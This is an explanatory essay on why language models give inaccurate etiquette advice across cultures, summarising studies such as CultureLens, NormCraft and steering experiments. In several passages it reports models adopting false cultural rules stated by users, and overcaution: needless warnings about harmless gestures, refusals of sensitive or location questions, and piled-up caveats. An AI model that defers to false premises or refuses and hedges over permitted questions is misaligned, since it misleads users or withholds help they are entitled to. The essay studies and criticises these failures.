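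Reporting bias is the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. It arises partly because people leave out what their readers already know and write about what interests them. A Japanese host has no reason to record that her guests laid their chopsticks beside the bowl, while a travel writer has a good reason to warn visitors against standing them upright in the rice. A model trained on writing by both may describe the taboo accurately but predict poorly how much a particular host would mind.

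People are especially unlikely to write that something doesn't matter, as researchers found when they looked for acceptable gestures for MC-SIGNS. A model that learned from such text would warn too often, as GPT-4o did about the chin flick. Reporting bias could also explain why models' estimates were better for kissing and flirting than for talking. However, researchers didn't examine the training text in either case.

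Ordinary customs do appear in text indirectly. Gordon and Van Durme point out that someone who drops a glass and remarks that it didn't break implies that dropped glasses usually do. Similarly, a complaint that an aunt sent a visitor home without even a cup of tea implies that aunts usually offer one. A model could learn the custom from such remarks if its training text contained enough of them.

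### Do larger models fill in the gaps?

Colours are a simple test of this, because people agree on the colour of a banana but have little reason to mention it. In a large collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana". *The World of an Octopus* (2021) reports that language models' mistakes about colours tracked this kind of distortion in the text. Training on pictures as well as words reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

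The models in that study were small, but Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested much larger ones on the colours of 521 objects. Picking the colour that appears most often beside an object's name in books gave the right answer 36% of the time, and the best small models did about as well. With five examples in the prompt, the largest version of Google's PaLM reached 65% and the largest GPT-3 reached 63%. For objects with one usual colour, they scored 81% and 82%, against 44% for the word counts. The largest models had therefore learned more than which words appear side by side.

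This weakens the simplest version of the reporting-bias explanation, in which a model just repeats the most common phrase. But a banana is yellow in every country, so a model can combine clues from text written anywhere. It has far fewer clues about how hosts in one Bulgarian town respond to a refusal.

Advice about manners may also depend on distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, which is difficult for models. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains that impossible events almost never appear in text, which makes them easy to rule out, while unlikely events appear often because people find them worth mentioning. A guest in Tehran could accept tea at the first offer or the third, and needs to know which is more usual.

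Increasing the amount of data helped much less with things that people routinely leave out of picture captions. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could choose the correct description of what a pictured object is *not*. Guessing would score 25%. Five sizes of OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, scored between 11.5% and 13.2%. Adding captions translated from other languages raised the smallest one's score only from 11.5% to 15.5%. Among commercial models from 2024, GPT-4o scored 22% and OpenAI's o1 scored 65%.

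The researchers also showed that the omissions come from habit. They asked people to caption 100 pictures, and only 2% of the captions mentioned something absent under ordinary instructions, compared with 52% when the researchers asked for it. People can probably also say which behaviour nobody minds in their town, but they rarely have a reason to.

### An American starting point

If a model starts from American habits, naming a country in the prompt has to change its answer a lot for some countries and very little for others. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compares eight models with people in six countries on cultural dimensions. The models' answers were closest to Americans' answers, whether or not the prompt named a nationality. Telling the models to answer as Americans reduced their total distance from the American results by another 13%, so their default was close to American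 norms but not identical.

CultureLens, an October 2026 test by Arif and colleagues, examines what happens inside models as well as what they answer. It is based on the Cultural Atlas and covers 75 countries. In an Indonesian scenario, a guest at a birthday party gives the host a wrapped present. According to the Atlas, the host should put it aside to open later, and the wrong option is to open it right away.

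The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B. The models either chose between the two options or wrote their own advice, which two other models graded. The table shows how often the answers matched the Atlas.

| What the prompt added to the situation | Llama: chosen / written | Gemma: chosen / written | Qwen: chosen / written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.9% / 43.7% | 77.8% / 40.4% | 75.9% / 51.9% |
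| The country | 75.6% / 58.2% | 83.7% / 63.2% | 87.3% / 74.5% |
| The country and the Atlas's rule | 93.4% / 92.6% | 98.1% / 93.1% | 98.3% / 95.5% |
| The country and the opposite rule | 36.0% / 17.6% | 29.1% / 16.2% | 44.0% / 42.9% |

When the prompt named no country, the written advice matched the Atlas 22 to 26 percentage points more often for five English-speaking countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) than for the rest. Naming the country cut this gap to between 7 and 9 points.

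Arif and colleagues also compared the numbers that each model computes just before it answers, with and without the country's name in the prompt. Naming the United States changed these numbers least in all three models. The more a country's name changed the numbers, the more it improved the advice about that country, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. A model with no country in its prompt therefore behaves much as if the prompt had named the United States. But the prompts were all in English, which is itself a hint that the party may be in an English-speaking country.

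Guessing could account for most of the gap between the chosen and the written answers. With two options, a model that can answer for a share *k* of the customs without guessing, and guesses the rest, will be right *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 of the time. Llama's score of 75.6% after the prompt named the country would correspond to a *k* of 51%, Gemma's 83.7% to 67%, and Qwen's 87.3% to 75%. Their written advice was right 58%, 63% and 74.5% of the time, which is about the same on average. Even so, a multiple-choice score overstates how good the advice a traveller gets would be.

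Models may default to American norms because so much of their training text is in English. If so, further training on another language should move a model towards its speakers' values. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports that AceGPT-7B, which its developers trained on Arabic text, did not move towards Arab values, and that Chinese-developed Qwen2.5 models gave answers emphasising self-expression, a pattern more typical of Western countries. The paper attributes the apparent Western bias mainly to the measure, a set of ten survey questions in English. If that is right, the results are weak evidence either way about the effect of training text.

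### When the prompt contains a false rule

In the last row of the table, the prompt stated the opposite of the Atlas's rule, for example that Indonesians open gifts at once. The models' written advice matched the Atlas 32 to 47 percentage points less often than when the prompt named only the country. When the models chose between options, they scored below 50%, so they were following the false rule rather than guessing.

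The models might never have learned the custom, or they might have learned it but followed the false rule in the prompt anyway. To find out which, Arif and colleagues blocked the models' attention to the false rule. Attention is the mechanism that passes information from earlier words in a prompt to later ones, so the models had to answer without access to the rule.

| Written advice that matched the Atlas | Llama | Gemma |
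|---|---|---|
| Customs the model got right from the country alone, with the false rule visible | 25.5% | 17.6% |
| The same customs, with the false rule blocked | 88.9% | 85.7% |
| Customs the model got wrong from the country alone, with the false rule visible | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| The same customs, with the false rule blocked | 13.9% | 25.8% |

Blocking the rule restored most of the answers that the models could already give, but helped much less with the others. This kind of blocking isn't possible in most of Qwen's layers, so the researchers instead erased the model's internal record of the false rule, which raised its share of matching answers by 29.5 percentage points.

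When a model can no longer access a rule, it unsurprisingly answers as though it hadn't seen it. Most of this effect comes from a few layers. Blocking the rule in only four of Llama's 32 layers produced 73% of the full effect, and blocking it in six of Gemma's 48 layers produced 86%. The models took in true and false rules at the same depth, and seem to have done little to check either against what they had learned about the country.

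Naming the country even made two of the models less likely to resist the false rule. Llama's resistance rate fell from 28% to 18% and Gemma's from 26% to 17%, while Qwen's stayed at about 44%. When the country was named, many of the answers presented the false rule as a custom of that country. Resistance rose when the user questioned the rule after stating it, reaching 43% for Llama, 60% for Gemma and 91% for Qwen.

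A traveller who has read a guidebook may therefore get worse advice than one who hasn't. Suppose the hotel guest in Sofia writes, "I know that a nod means no here, so is breakfast extra?" A model that defers to users would base its answer on that rule, even if it had also learned the second set of Bulgarian signs.

### Training models to resist false rules

Arif and colleagues next trained the models further on customs from 67 countries and tested them on eight others. One version of the training used only correct advice. The other added prompts with values, true rules and false rules, along with answers that corrected the false ones. These are the shares of written advice that matched the Atlas in the eight new countries:

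| Model and further training | Prompt names the country | Prompt adds the true rule | Prompt adds a false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 60.2% | 91.5% | 17.1% |
| Llama, correct advice | 67.0% | 99.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama, with corrections | 68.2% | 85.5% | 85.9% |
| Gemma, none | 62.5% | 93.8% | 15.7% |
| Gemma, correct advice | 70.5% | 99.8% | 4.1% |
| Gemma, with corrections | 70.4% | 86.9% | 87.8% |
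| Qwen, none | 73.7% | 95.3% | 47.3% |
| Qwen, correct advice | 77.3% | 100.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen, with corrections | 74.4% | 88.8% | 93.4% |

Training on correct advice improved the models' answers when they were given only the country, but made them more likely to accept a false rule. Adding corrections made them much less likely to accept false rules and slightly less likely to accept true ones.

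The improvement is larger than the models' knowledge of these countries would suggest. Llama gave the documented advice for 68% of customs when the prompt only named the country, but it accepted true rules and rejected false ones about 86% of the time. Recognising a custom may be easier than recalling it, which could explain part of the difference. Another possible explanation is that the opposite of an Indonesian custom often resembles an American one, so a model could score well by rejecting any rule about Indonesia that sounds American.

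Such a model might also correct an Indonesian user who accurately said that her family opens presents at the party. Arif and colleagues found that this training also made models less likely to follow a genuine request from a person in the scenario. If the guest asked the host to open the present now, a sensible adviser would ignore the national rule, but the trained model might still apply it.

### Do raters reward the familiar answer?

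Training a model as an assistant could also reinforce familiar rules, if human raters prefer them. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that raters systematically favour familiar text, a tendency it calls typicality bias. Citing that work, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that raters tend to prefer the answer to which the original model gave a higher probability, even when both are equally correct. A rater in Ohio who sees two correct answers about etiquette in Vietnam may choose the one she has heard before.

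Even a modest preference among raters for familiar answers can have a large effect. Training on raters' preferences usually rewards the answers they prefer and penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour. If raters give each answer a bonus proportional to the logarithm of its original probability, ideal training would raise each probability to a power greater than 1, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a model originally gave a familiar rule 60% of the time and two local answers 20% of the time each. With a power of 2, the familiar rule would rise to 82% and the local answers would fall to 9% each.

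Using models as raters might not avoid the problem, because LLM judges also tend to favour text they can easily predict. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that later training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely increases how much it favours predictable writing as a judge. Further training does not always narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that training on sample answers can make a model's answers more or less varied than the target, depending on the model and the data.

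The evidence on culture and etiquette is mixed too. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) found that training on preferences improved models' abilities in several languages but created disparities between English dialects and between opinions from different countries. In PACT, assistant training made some models stricter about customs and others more lenient.

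Preference training seems to have helped on NormAd's etiquette stories. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* reports that OLMo 7B was more accurate with this training than when it had only learned from sample answers. This is evidence against the idea that raters generally make etiquette advice worse. But a model would also score higher on NormAd if the training had made it more likely to apply the Atlas's rules.

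Safety training can hide what a model has learned. Zahraei and colleagues included 29 questions on sensitive subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. Models with assistant training refused 23.9% of these, compared with 12.4% of harmless questions. The researchers then looked at the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers when it refused. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the survey average, these hidden answers scored 0.718, while the answers models gave without refusing scored 0.690.

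The difference is small, and models may have refused questions that were easier to get right. Zahraei and colleagues found no such difference on moderately sensitive questions. So hidden answers probably don't explain bad advice about tea or gifts. They might matter more for gestures with a sexual or political meaning, which a model may refuse to discuss.

### Which explanations can the evidence separate?

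Missing knowledge is a large part of the problem. Even when the prompt named the country and contained nothing misleading, between a quarter and two fifths of the written advice in CultureLens failed to match the Atlas. But missing knowledge can't be the whole problem, because blocking a false rule restored answers that the models already had.

Training a model as an assistant can't be the only cause either, at least for food and clothing, because OLMo-7B had no such training and still gave generic answers and borrowed from better-documented cultures. Training on raters' preferences may strengthen these tendencies, but none of these studies measured how often a model gave a familiar etiquette rule before and after it.

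Frequency and reporting bias are much harder to tell apart, since people write more about striking customs. Li and colleagues counted documents that mention the foods, but not how many people in each country eat them. Gordon and Van Durme compared how often things appear in text with how often they occur in the world, but didn't test advice about manners. To separate the two explanations for a rule such as the Bulgarian nod, researchers would need to know how often people write about it, how often Bulgarians follow it and how often models repeat it.

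An American default overlaps with both because it describes a model's starting assumptions, not how the model acquired them. The amount of American text, the English prompts and the choice of raters could all contribute to it. An American default can't explain some answers, though, such as a chatbot taking the Sofia receptionist's nod for a no. The chatbot may have learned that rule from travel pages or picked it up from the traveller's question.

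## What reduces these errors?

If a chatbot learned the rule about Bulgarian nods from travel pages, showing it more travel pages may not help. A remedy helps the traveller in Sofia if it brings the answer closer to what the receptionist probably meant. Adding national detail, such as the Bulgarian word for breakfast, doesn't necessarily do this.

Some kinds of training correct particular mistakes. Llama 3 became better at taarof after training on it, and training on corrections taught models to reject false rules. Asking in the local language also helps with some countries. But developers can't write training examples for every custom and household, so researchers have also had models look customs up, drawn out what models have already learned, and made models list the relevant customs before answering.

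### Looking customs up

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds text related to the user's question and adds it to the prompt before the model answers. Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) tested two versions in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*. One drew on a knowledge base they assembled from four existing collections, including one of stereotypes, and the other used Google's search engine.

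The knowledge base tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2 7B. The web search tests used only Gemini, because the other two models' interfaces didn't offer web search at the time.

| Test | What the model had to do | Effect of web search on Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| BLEnD, about 34,000 questions | Answer questions about everyday life in ten countries | More accurate |
| NormAd, about 2,600 stories | Decide whether someone's behaviour was acceptable | More accurate |
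| Stereotype test, about 4,600 questions | Decline to guess a person's nationality from one trait | Much worse |
| Stories rated by 90 people | Write a story set in the rater's country | No significant difference |

On BLEnD's questions about Ethiopia, web search raised Gemini's accuracy from 60.3% to 74.2%, while the best version of the knowledge base reached only 62.9%. For example, when asked for the most popular sports team in Ethiopia, Gemini chose Real Madrid without search. With search, it chose "coffee", the correct answer, which refers to the football club Ethiopian Coffee.

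The improvement on NormAd is weaker evidence of better advice because NormAd is based on the Cultural Atlas, which is online. Gemini may have scored higher just because its search found the pages containing the answers.

On NormAd, the knowledge base helped GPT-4o mini when the prompt gave only a story and a country, but the model did best without it when the prompt also gave a general value, such as respect. The retrieved text was often about the right country but the wrong situation, or the reverse. Having the model discard irrelevant text first reduced this problem but did not solve it.

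In the stereotype test, a typical question described someone as "a fighter" and asked whether the person was Albanian, Afghan, Filipino or Guyanese. The only correct response was a question mark, meaning that the model was unsure. Gemini did best without retrieved text, and chose the stereotyped nationality considerably more often with web search. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that text from the web can make a stereotype look like a fact. The test was about nationalities rather than etiquette, but the same thing could happen when a search for Bulgarian nodding finds several pages that repeat the familiar rule.

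For the last test, the researchers recruited nine people from each of ten countries, including Ethiopia, Iran, Mexico and the United Kingdom. Each person read stories set in their own country and rated how culturally informed each story was on a scale from 0 to 4, without knowing which version of Gemini had written it. Half of the ten prompts concerned manners, such as arriving at a dinner party at an acceptable time or bringing a suitable gift.

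Neither the knowledge base nor web search made a significant difference to the ratings (p = 0.83), and the study was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected a moderate effect. But when given search results, Gemini sometimes summarised a story instead of telling one, and the raters marked it down, so web search might have done better with prompts that asked for advice instead of stories.

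The published stories about a meal in Mexico show how an answer can gain detail without describing manners any better. The prompt asked for guests of different ages who all behave acceptably. In the story Gemini wrote with web search, the guests eat mole, enchiladas and pozole, but the story says little about manners except that the children listen respectfully to their elders. In the version written without retrieved text, the host at least greets his guests with embraces. These are single examples, but the raters' scores, which are better evidence, point the same way.

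All three models were small and dated from 2024 or early 2025, and all the prompts were in English. Newer assistants search better and can compare several pages. They still depend on what people have written, and may find nothing online that explains what a receptionist means.

### Drawing out what a model has learned

A model may not need to look up a custom it has already learned. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered orange, but when the question mentioned Japan, it answered green, the usual colour there. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens by comparing questions that named a country, as in "I live in Turkey", with questions that only implied one through the language used.

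Their test has almost 12,000 questions about Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Each question has two possible answers, one of which is American. Some ask which name or city is most likely to be the user's, and others are about food, drink, traditions or laws. Most of the seven models chose the local answer at least 10 percentage points more often when the question was in English and named the country than when it was in the local language and didn't name the country. The gap was generally smaller for larger models. It was 20 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 37 for the 8B version.

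A single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, closed most of the gap. This helps travellers, who usually mention where they are. The gap matters more for a person in Istanbul who asks in Turkish and sees no need to name Turkey.

Language is an imperfect clue to where a user lives, though, since someone writing in Turkish may live in Berlin. When the prompt gave no country, GPT-4o refused to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names. The test penalises these refusals, even though the prompts didn't show where the user lived.

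Naming the country also had a drawback. The researchers had the models complete 24 open-ended tasks, such as inventing a holiday or writing a bedtime story, 30 times each. When the prompt named the country, the texts became more alike, and GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated them more stereotyped. A user who mentions Turkey while asking for a bedtime story may get more Turkish scenery than the story needs.

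### Steering a model from inside

The researchers tried to get the local answers without the stereotypes by steering Gemma 2 9B. A model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Steering changes these numbers while the model writes, without changing the prompt.

The researchers first ran many questions through the model with a phrase such as "I live in Turkey" and recorded the activations at one layer. They did the same without the phrase, averaged each set and subtracted the second average from the first. The resulting list of differences is a steering vector, *v*. As the model wrote each new token, they replaced its activations *h* at that layer with

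*h* + α*v*

where α sets the strength. For example, suppose one activation averages 0.8 when the prompt names Turkey and 0.3 when it doesn't. The difference is 0.5, so with α at 2 the researchers would add 1.0 to that activation for each new token.

To choose the layers, they copied activations from one prompt into another and watched when the answer changed. The country had most influence in the middle and later layers, whether the prompt named it or implied it. These are the shares of questions on which Gemma chose the local answer:

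| Questions about | Language only | Language and steering | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 42.6% | 79.7% | 100.0% |
| Names | 60.7% | 73.7% | 90.9% |
| Food, drink, traditions and laws | 55.7% | 60.6% | 78.6% |
| CulturalBench, an existing cultural test | 75.2% | 76.9% | 86.0% |

Steering worked well for names and cities but added only 2 to 5 points on the two sets closest to customs. Naming the country worked better on all four sets. The vector therefore seems to carry a stronger signal about which country the model should write about than about what people do there.

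The case for steering therefore rests on the open-ended texts. GPT-4o compared pairs of them and chose the more stereotyped text, and then the one more faithful to the culture. Faithful meant accurate, respectful and alert to differences within the culture. Higher scores mean that GPT-4o chose that kind of text more often:

| Language of the prompt | Stereotyped: country named | Stereotyped: steered | Faithful: country named | Faithful: steered |
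|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 12.5% | 11.4% | 18.3% | 45.6% |
| English | 40.3% | 15.6% | 14.7% | 16.4% |
| French | 19.2% | 26.7% | 16.9% | 30.6% |
| Russian | 15.8% | 8.9% | 20.6% | 25.0% |
| Turkish | 22.2% | 10.3% | 26.7% | 20.0% |

Steering made the texts less stereotyped in every language except French, and more faithful in every language except Turkish. But the published margins of error overlap in eight of the ten comparisons, so the only clear results are fewer stereotypes in English and greater faithfulness in Bengali.

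These judgements also come from a language model, GPT-4o. It may have the same misconceptions about Bangladesh as Gemma, in which case it would judge answers containing them to be faithful. Veselovsky and colleagues recommend a study with people from the cultures concerned, and one of their examples shows why. When Gemma was asked for a local recipe and steered towards the United States, it wrote one for "true Texas chili" that included kidney beans, which Texan purists leave out.

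Steering wouldn't help a traveller directly, because it requires access to the model's internal numbers. A developer could build it into an assistant, but would have to decide which country to steer towards. A vector for Bulgaria also can't show whether a receptionist is using the lifted-chin signs or the standard ones.

### Listing the customs before answering

NormCraft, a system by Zhang and colleagues, uses two models. The first, a norm generator, takes the user's situation and lists the customs that apply. The second, the responder, receives both the situation and the list before it answers. The responder needs no further training, so one generator can serve many assistants.

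To make the training examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned PACT rules covering 124 countries and regions into three kinds of scene, in which someone is about to act, follows the rule or breaks it. For a rule about putting a wrapped present aside, for instance, the host might be holding the present, putting it on a shelf or tearing it open. The generator had to state the same custom in all three, so it couldn't treat whatever the host did as the custom.

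On SafeWorld, a set of 483 questions with reference norms attached, the researchers used two measures. Coverage is the share of answers that include at least one claim matching the reference. Faithfulness is the average share of an answer's claims about norms that match it. A 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5 9B, listed the norms, and the smaller Qwen3.5 4B answered:

| How Qwen3.5 4B answered | Coverage | Faithfulness |
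|---|---|---|
| Directly | 52.4% | 31.7% |
| With customs retrieved from the training examples | 49–51% | 28–31% |
| After further training on sample answers | 58.8% | 39.1% |
| With norms from the 9B model before NormCraft training | 72.7% | 43.4% |
| With norms from the same 9B model, shown three examples | 74.1% | 49.3% |
| With norms from the NormCraft generator | 76.8% | 53.2% |

Having the larger model list norms raised coverage by 20 points, and the special training added another 4. The training accounted for a larger share of the gain in faithfulness, nearly half.

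Two people also scored 200 of the answers without knowing which system had produced them. They confirmed that NormCraft was better than answering directly, but the untrained generator with three examples did about as well, with 75% coverage against NormCraft's 73%. This check covered only 50 questions, so it could have missed a modest difference either way. A developer could still try the untrained generator before paying to train one.

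Retrieving rules from the same training examples slightly lowered the scores. As with the knowledge base on NormAd, a collection of customs helped little when the program retrieved the wrong ones. Identifying which custom applies seems to be a separate skill, and the generator was better at it.

On CultureBank, a set of questions drawn from online discussions of culture, NormCraft hardly changed coverage (from 81.3% to 81.6%) but raised faithfulness from 17.2% to 28.1%. Further training on sample answers raised faithfulness more, to 34.9%. The generator helped all 14 responders tested on SafeWorld, and generally helped small models most. On a multiple-choice test about social knowledge, the largest responder's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. The leading assistants of late 2026 may therefore gain less than a 4-billion-parameter model did.

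All these scores measure agreement with written norms. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their references may leave out valid alternatives, and that advice can match a reference and still be wrong for a particular person. They also warn that a wrong or overly broad norm can mislead the responder. This problem could be serious, since the models tested in CultureLens usually followed a false rule once it was in the prompt. NormCraft puts a rule in the prompt every time, without estimating how likely the rule is to be right.

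The training examples may create another problem because each began with a custom, so the generator had little chance to learn that sometimes no special custom matters. In the researchers' illustration, a user asks about sunscreen and the responder, prompted by the generated norms, adds advice about local expectations for clothing. A visitor to a conservative town might appreciate that advice, but for someone sitting in a private garden it is an unnecessary detail about the country.

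### Noticing that customs may differ, and asking

Retrieval, steering and generated norms are all meant to add more of the right knowledge to the answer. Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) argue in *Meta-Cultural Competence* that adding knowledge can't be enough, because there are too many groups and their customs keep changing. Everyone belongs to several groups at once, by age, religion, region or occupation, and at least one of these groups probably appears only rarely in the training text.

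The argument uses a thought experiment about an octopus. Two pairs of friends are stranded on two islands, one friend from each pair on each island, and they exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns each pair's habits so well that it can cut the line and impersonate the people on one island. Then someone from a third pair arrives and asks for her friend, but the octopus has never seen how these two talk.

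The octopus could claim that the friend isn't there, which is like refusing to serve unfamiliar users. It could bluff, using the habits of the first two pairs, much as a model applies a default norm. It could stop now and then to study new messages, much as developers periodically retrain a model, but newcomers won't arrive on that schedule. Saha and colleagues prefer a fourth option, in which the octopus notices that the conversation is unfamiliar, keeps it going and learns from the newcomer as quickly as possible.

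A model with meta-cultural competence recognises that an answer varies between groups, even when it doesn't know each group's answer. It also states its assumptions and asks the user for the information it needs.

To measure the first part, they use entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If a model gives each possible answer *i* a probability *pᵢ*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

People drive on the right in about two thirds of countries and on the left in the rest. A model that reflected this split would have an entropy of 0.92 bits when asked which side people drive on. If the question named Kenya, the entropy should drop to zero, because everyone there drives on the left.

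Researchers tested whether naming the country reduced Llama 3.1 8B's uncertainty on 25 questions about each of five countries. It did so on 48% of the questions for India and the United States, 40% for China and Kenya, and 24% for Iran. On more than half of the questions for each country, then, the model was at least as certain before it knew which country the question was about. This was a demonstration with one small model, and the researchers didn't test whether asking users questions leads to better answers.

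The measure also suits driving better than etiquette, because it rewards a model for becoming more certain when the question names a country, and sometimes a good adviser should stay uncertain. If half the nods in Bulgaria mean no, the entropy for the meaning of a nod there should be 1, the maximum for two answers. A model that was sure every Bulgarian nod meant no would score better but make the same mistake that confuses the traveller in Sofia. A better version for etiquette would also test whether the model's uncertainty falls when the user describes the setting or the person.

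### A useful question

Suppose a traveller writes, "I asked the hotel receptionist in Sofia whether breakfast was included and she nodded. Does that mean no?" A good assistant might reply, "It can. Bulgarians often nod for no in quick, casual answers, but many nods there mean yes. Did she also say *da* (yes) or *ne* (no)?" The traveller remembers *da*, and the assistant confirms that breakfast is included. If the traveller doesn't remember either word, the assistant can suggest asking again and listening for one.

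The reply includes the usual rule, its relevant limit and a question about something the traveller may have noticed. A question about the receptionist's age or home town would be harder to answer and less likely to settle the matter. A general warning that customs vary would be true but wouldn't help the traveller get breakfast.

Answering a clarifying question takes the user time, so asking one helps only if the answer prevents enough errors. Suppose an Irish host has just offered tea, and the guest discreetly asks an assistant how to respond. Advice to decline the first offer will fail if the host doesn't offer again, which might happen three times in ten. Say that missing the tea causes the guest 10 points of annoyance and answering a question causes 1. Without a question, the average annoyance is 3 points. If the guest's answer lets the assistant cut its error rate to 15%, the average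 falls to 2.5, including the annoyance of the question. If it cuts the rate only to 25%, the average rises to 3.5, and the assistant should have given its advice without asking.

Whether an assistant should ask the user a question depends as much on the stakes of a mistake as on its likelihood. If a mistake could seriously offend someone or expose a guest to an allergen, asking is justified even if it only slightly lowers the risk. When there is no time to ask, an assistant can suggest something that works under either custom. For example, a guest who wants the tea they've been offered can say, "I'd love some, if you're making it," which accepts the offer without seeming to demand it.

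Too many caveats also make answers worse. GPT-4o's warnings about harmless gestures would have kept travellers from using them. If every answer ends with the same reminder that people differ, users may stop reading it and miss an important warning.

### What developers write down

Developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the spec as partly a target, so it isn't evidence of what ChatGPT does. According to thezvi's commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the early 2025 version had a heading about stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions. This is close to the second part of meta-cultural competence, though the heading is about requests in general.

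According to *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic wants Claude to give people a great deal of help without giving up honesty, careful thought or concern for the world. Anthropic's summary of the document describes an assistant that speaks frankly and treats users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. This would favour telling guests what the custom is and letting them choose. Anthropic may also give Claude more specific guidelines, often containing knowledge it lacks by default. The summary's examples are medical advice, cybersecurity, attempts to get around safeguards, and connections to other software.

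OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update to the Model Spec on 18 August 2026. The listed changes don't mention culture, but two could affect advice about manners: a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and a clarification of how an assistant should handle false or unsupported premises. According to the notes, OpenAI also announced in March 2026 that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer needless caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing".

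An assistant that only warns that customs vary has the first fault, and one that repeats the rule about Bulgarian nods as a fact has the second. The guidance on premises would matter if the traveller wrote, "I know that a nod means no here." That premise is neither plainly false nor unsupported, so the assistant would have to recognise that it is true of some nods and not others.
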